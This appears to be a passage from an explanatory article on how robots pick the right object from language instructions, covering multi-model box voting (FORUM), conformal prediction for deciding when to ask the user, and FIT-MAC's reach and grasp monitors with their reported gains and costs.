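FORUM uses three models from different families. Each draws a box around the object, and the method groups boxes that overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5. It keeps the group with boxes from the most models and returns the box that overlaps most with the others in that group. On 1,142 difficult descriptions, 69.8 per cent of its boxes were correct at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 65.1 per cent for the best of the three models alone.

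Averaging the overlapping boxes did about as well at that threshold, scoring 70.2 per cent. But at an IoU threshold of 0.9, averaging scored only 16.7 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for FORUM. The vote therefore helps to pick the right object, and returning one of the original boxes helps the box fit it closely.

FORUM always returns a box, even when no two models agree. Sato and colleagues report that its boxes were right more often when more models agreed, so a robot could stop when the models disagree. The method needs three model calls for every request.

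### When to ask the user

A robot that stops can ask, "Do you mean this mug or that one?" instead of abandoning the task. To ask only when necessary, it needs a measure of confidence that is calibrated, meaning that choices made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

Raw confidence scores are often not calibrated. *FIT-MAC* accepts evidence about the target at a score of 0.12 or higher, which would be a very low threshold if the score were a probability. Sato and colleagues also found that confidence was unreliable when a model had chosen a look-alike.

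Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such scores into a rule for when to ask. The designer first collects scenes in which the right object is known. For each one, they calculate:

s = 1 − the score the model gave to the right object

They sort these values from smallest to largest. With 100 scenes, they take the 91st value as the threshold (101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up) to keep the right object among the options at least 90 per cent of the time. In a new scene, the robot keeps every object for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the threshold. If one object remains, the robot takes it; otherwise, it asks for help.

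Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the robot keeps every object with a score of at least 0.3. If the red mug scores 0.55 and the blue mug 0.45, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.88 and 0.12, it takes the red mug.

The 90 per cent guarantee covers all requests together, including those where the robot asks. If the robot asks about 40 of 100 requests, up to 10 of the other 60, or 17 per cent, could still be wrong choices. A stricter guarantee would reduce the errors but make the robot ask more often.

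The guarantee also requires the new scenes to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If all of those scenes were lit with white light, the guarantee doesn't hold under a pink lamp, and the model may be confident and wrong. The designer would have to set the threshold using scenes with the lamps, camera positions and clutter that the robot will encounter. Even then, the errors could all occur in one kitchen with an unusual lamp.

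### Checks during the reach and after the grasp

A vision-language-action model without a marking step records no choice of object to check before it moves, but a monitor can track where the hand goes. The monitor in *FIT-MAC* first checks whether the marked target is still reliable and fits the instruction. It then measures whether the hand is getting closer to the target and, after the grasp, whether the object is getting closer to its destination. If there is no progress for a set time, it reports a failed movement.

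In one run, the robot had to take the bowl that was not between a plate and a ramekin. The system marked the right bowl, but at step 50 the monitor detected that the hand was moving toward the wrong target. A separate controller took over at the next step and guided the hand to the marked bowl, and the robot completed the task at step 105. The system could catch the error before the grasp because it had a correct mark to compare with the hand's movement.

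Such corrections helped most when the objects had moved from their usual places. In one set of tasks with grocery items, OpenVLA never succeeded alone, but it succeeded in 93.4 per cent of runs with the full system. Success fell to 70 per cent without the part that corrects the choice of target, and to 4 per cent without the second controller, which takes over the movement. Much of the improvement therefore came from that controller's ability to reach the marked place.

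The monitor also interfered with runs that would probably have gone well. When the team altered the objects in the grocery tasks, π0.5 on its own succeeded 98 per cent of the time. With *FIT-MAC*, the system intervened in every run and success fell to 92 per cent. Across ten combinations of task set and change, the system raised π0.5's success rate in five, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

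After the gripper closes, *FIT-MAC* checks whether the object moves with the hand. This can detect an empty gripper but not a wrong choice, such as a blue mug picked up instead of a red one. To catch that mistake, the robot has to identify the object it is holding. VLMs are still unreliable at judging such outcomes, as Guru and colleagues found in cluttered scenes.

A check after the grasp can still be useful if the robot can put the object back. In another example from *FIT-MAC*, the robot had already grasped the wrong bowl when the system redirected it to the right one. Picking up the wrong mug wastes some time, but a robot that has pulled a glass from under a stack of plates may not be able to undo the damage.

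Neither check would have caught the mistake with the bowl next to the ramekin. The gripper went to the marked bowl and lifted it, so the movement matched the mark. A second model could catch that error before the grasp by choosing a bowl from the original image and instruction without seeing the first model's mark. This would help only when the second model didn't make the same mistake.
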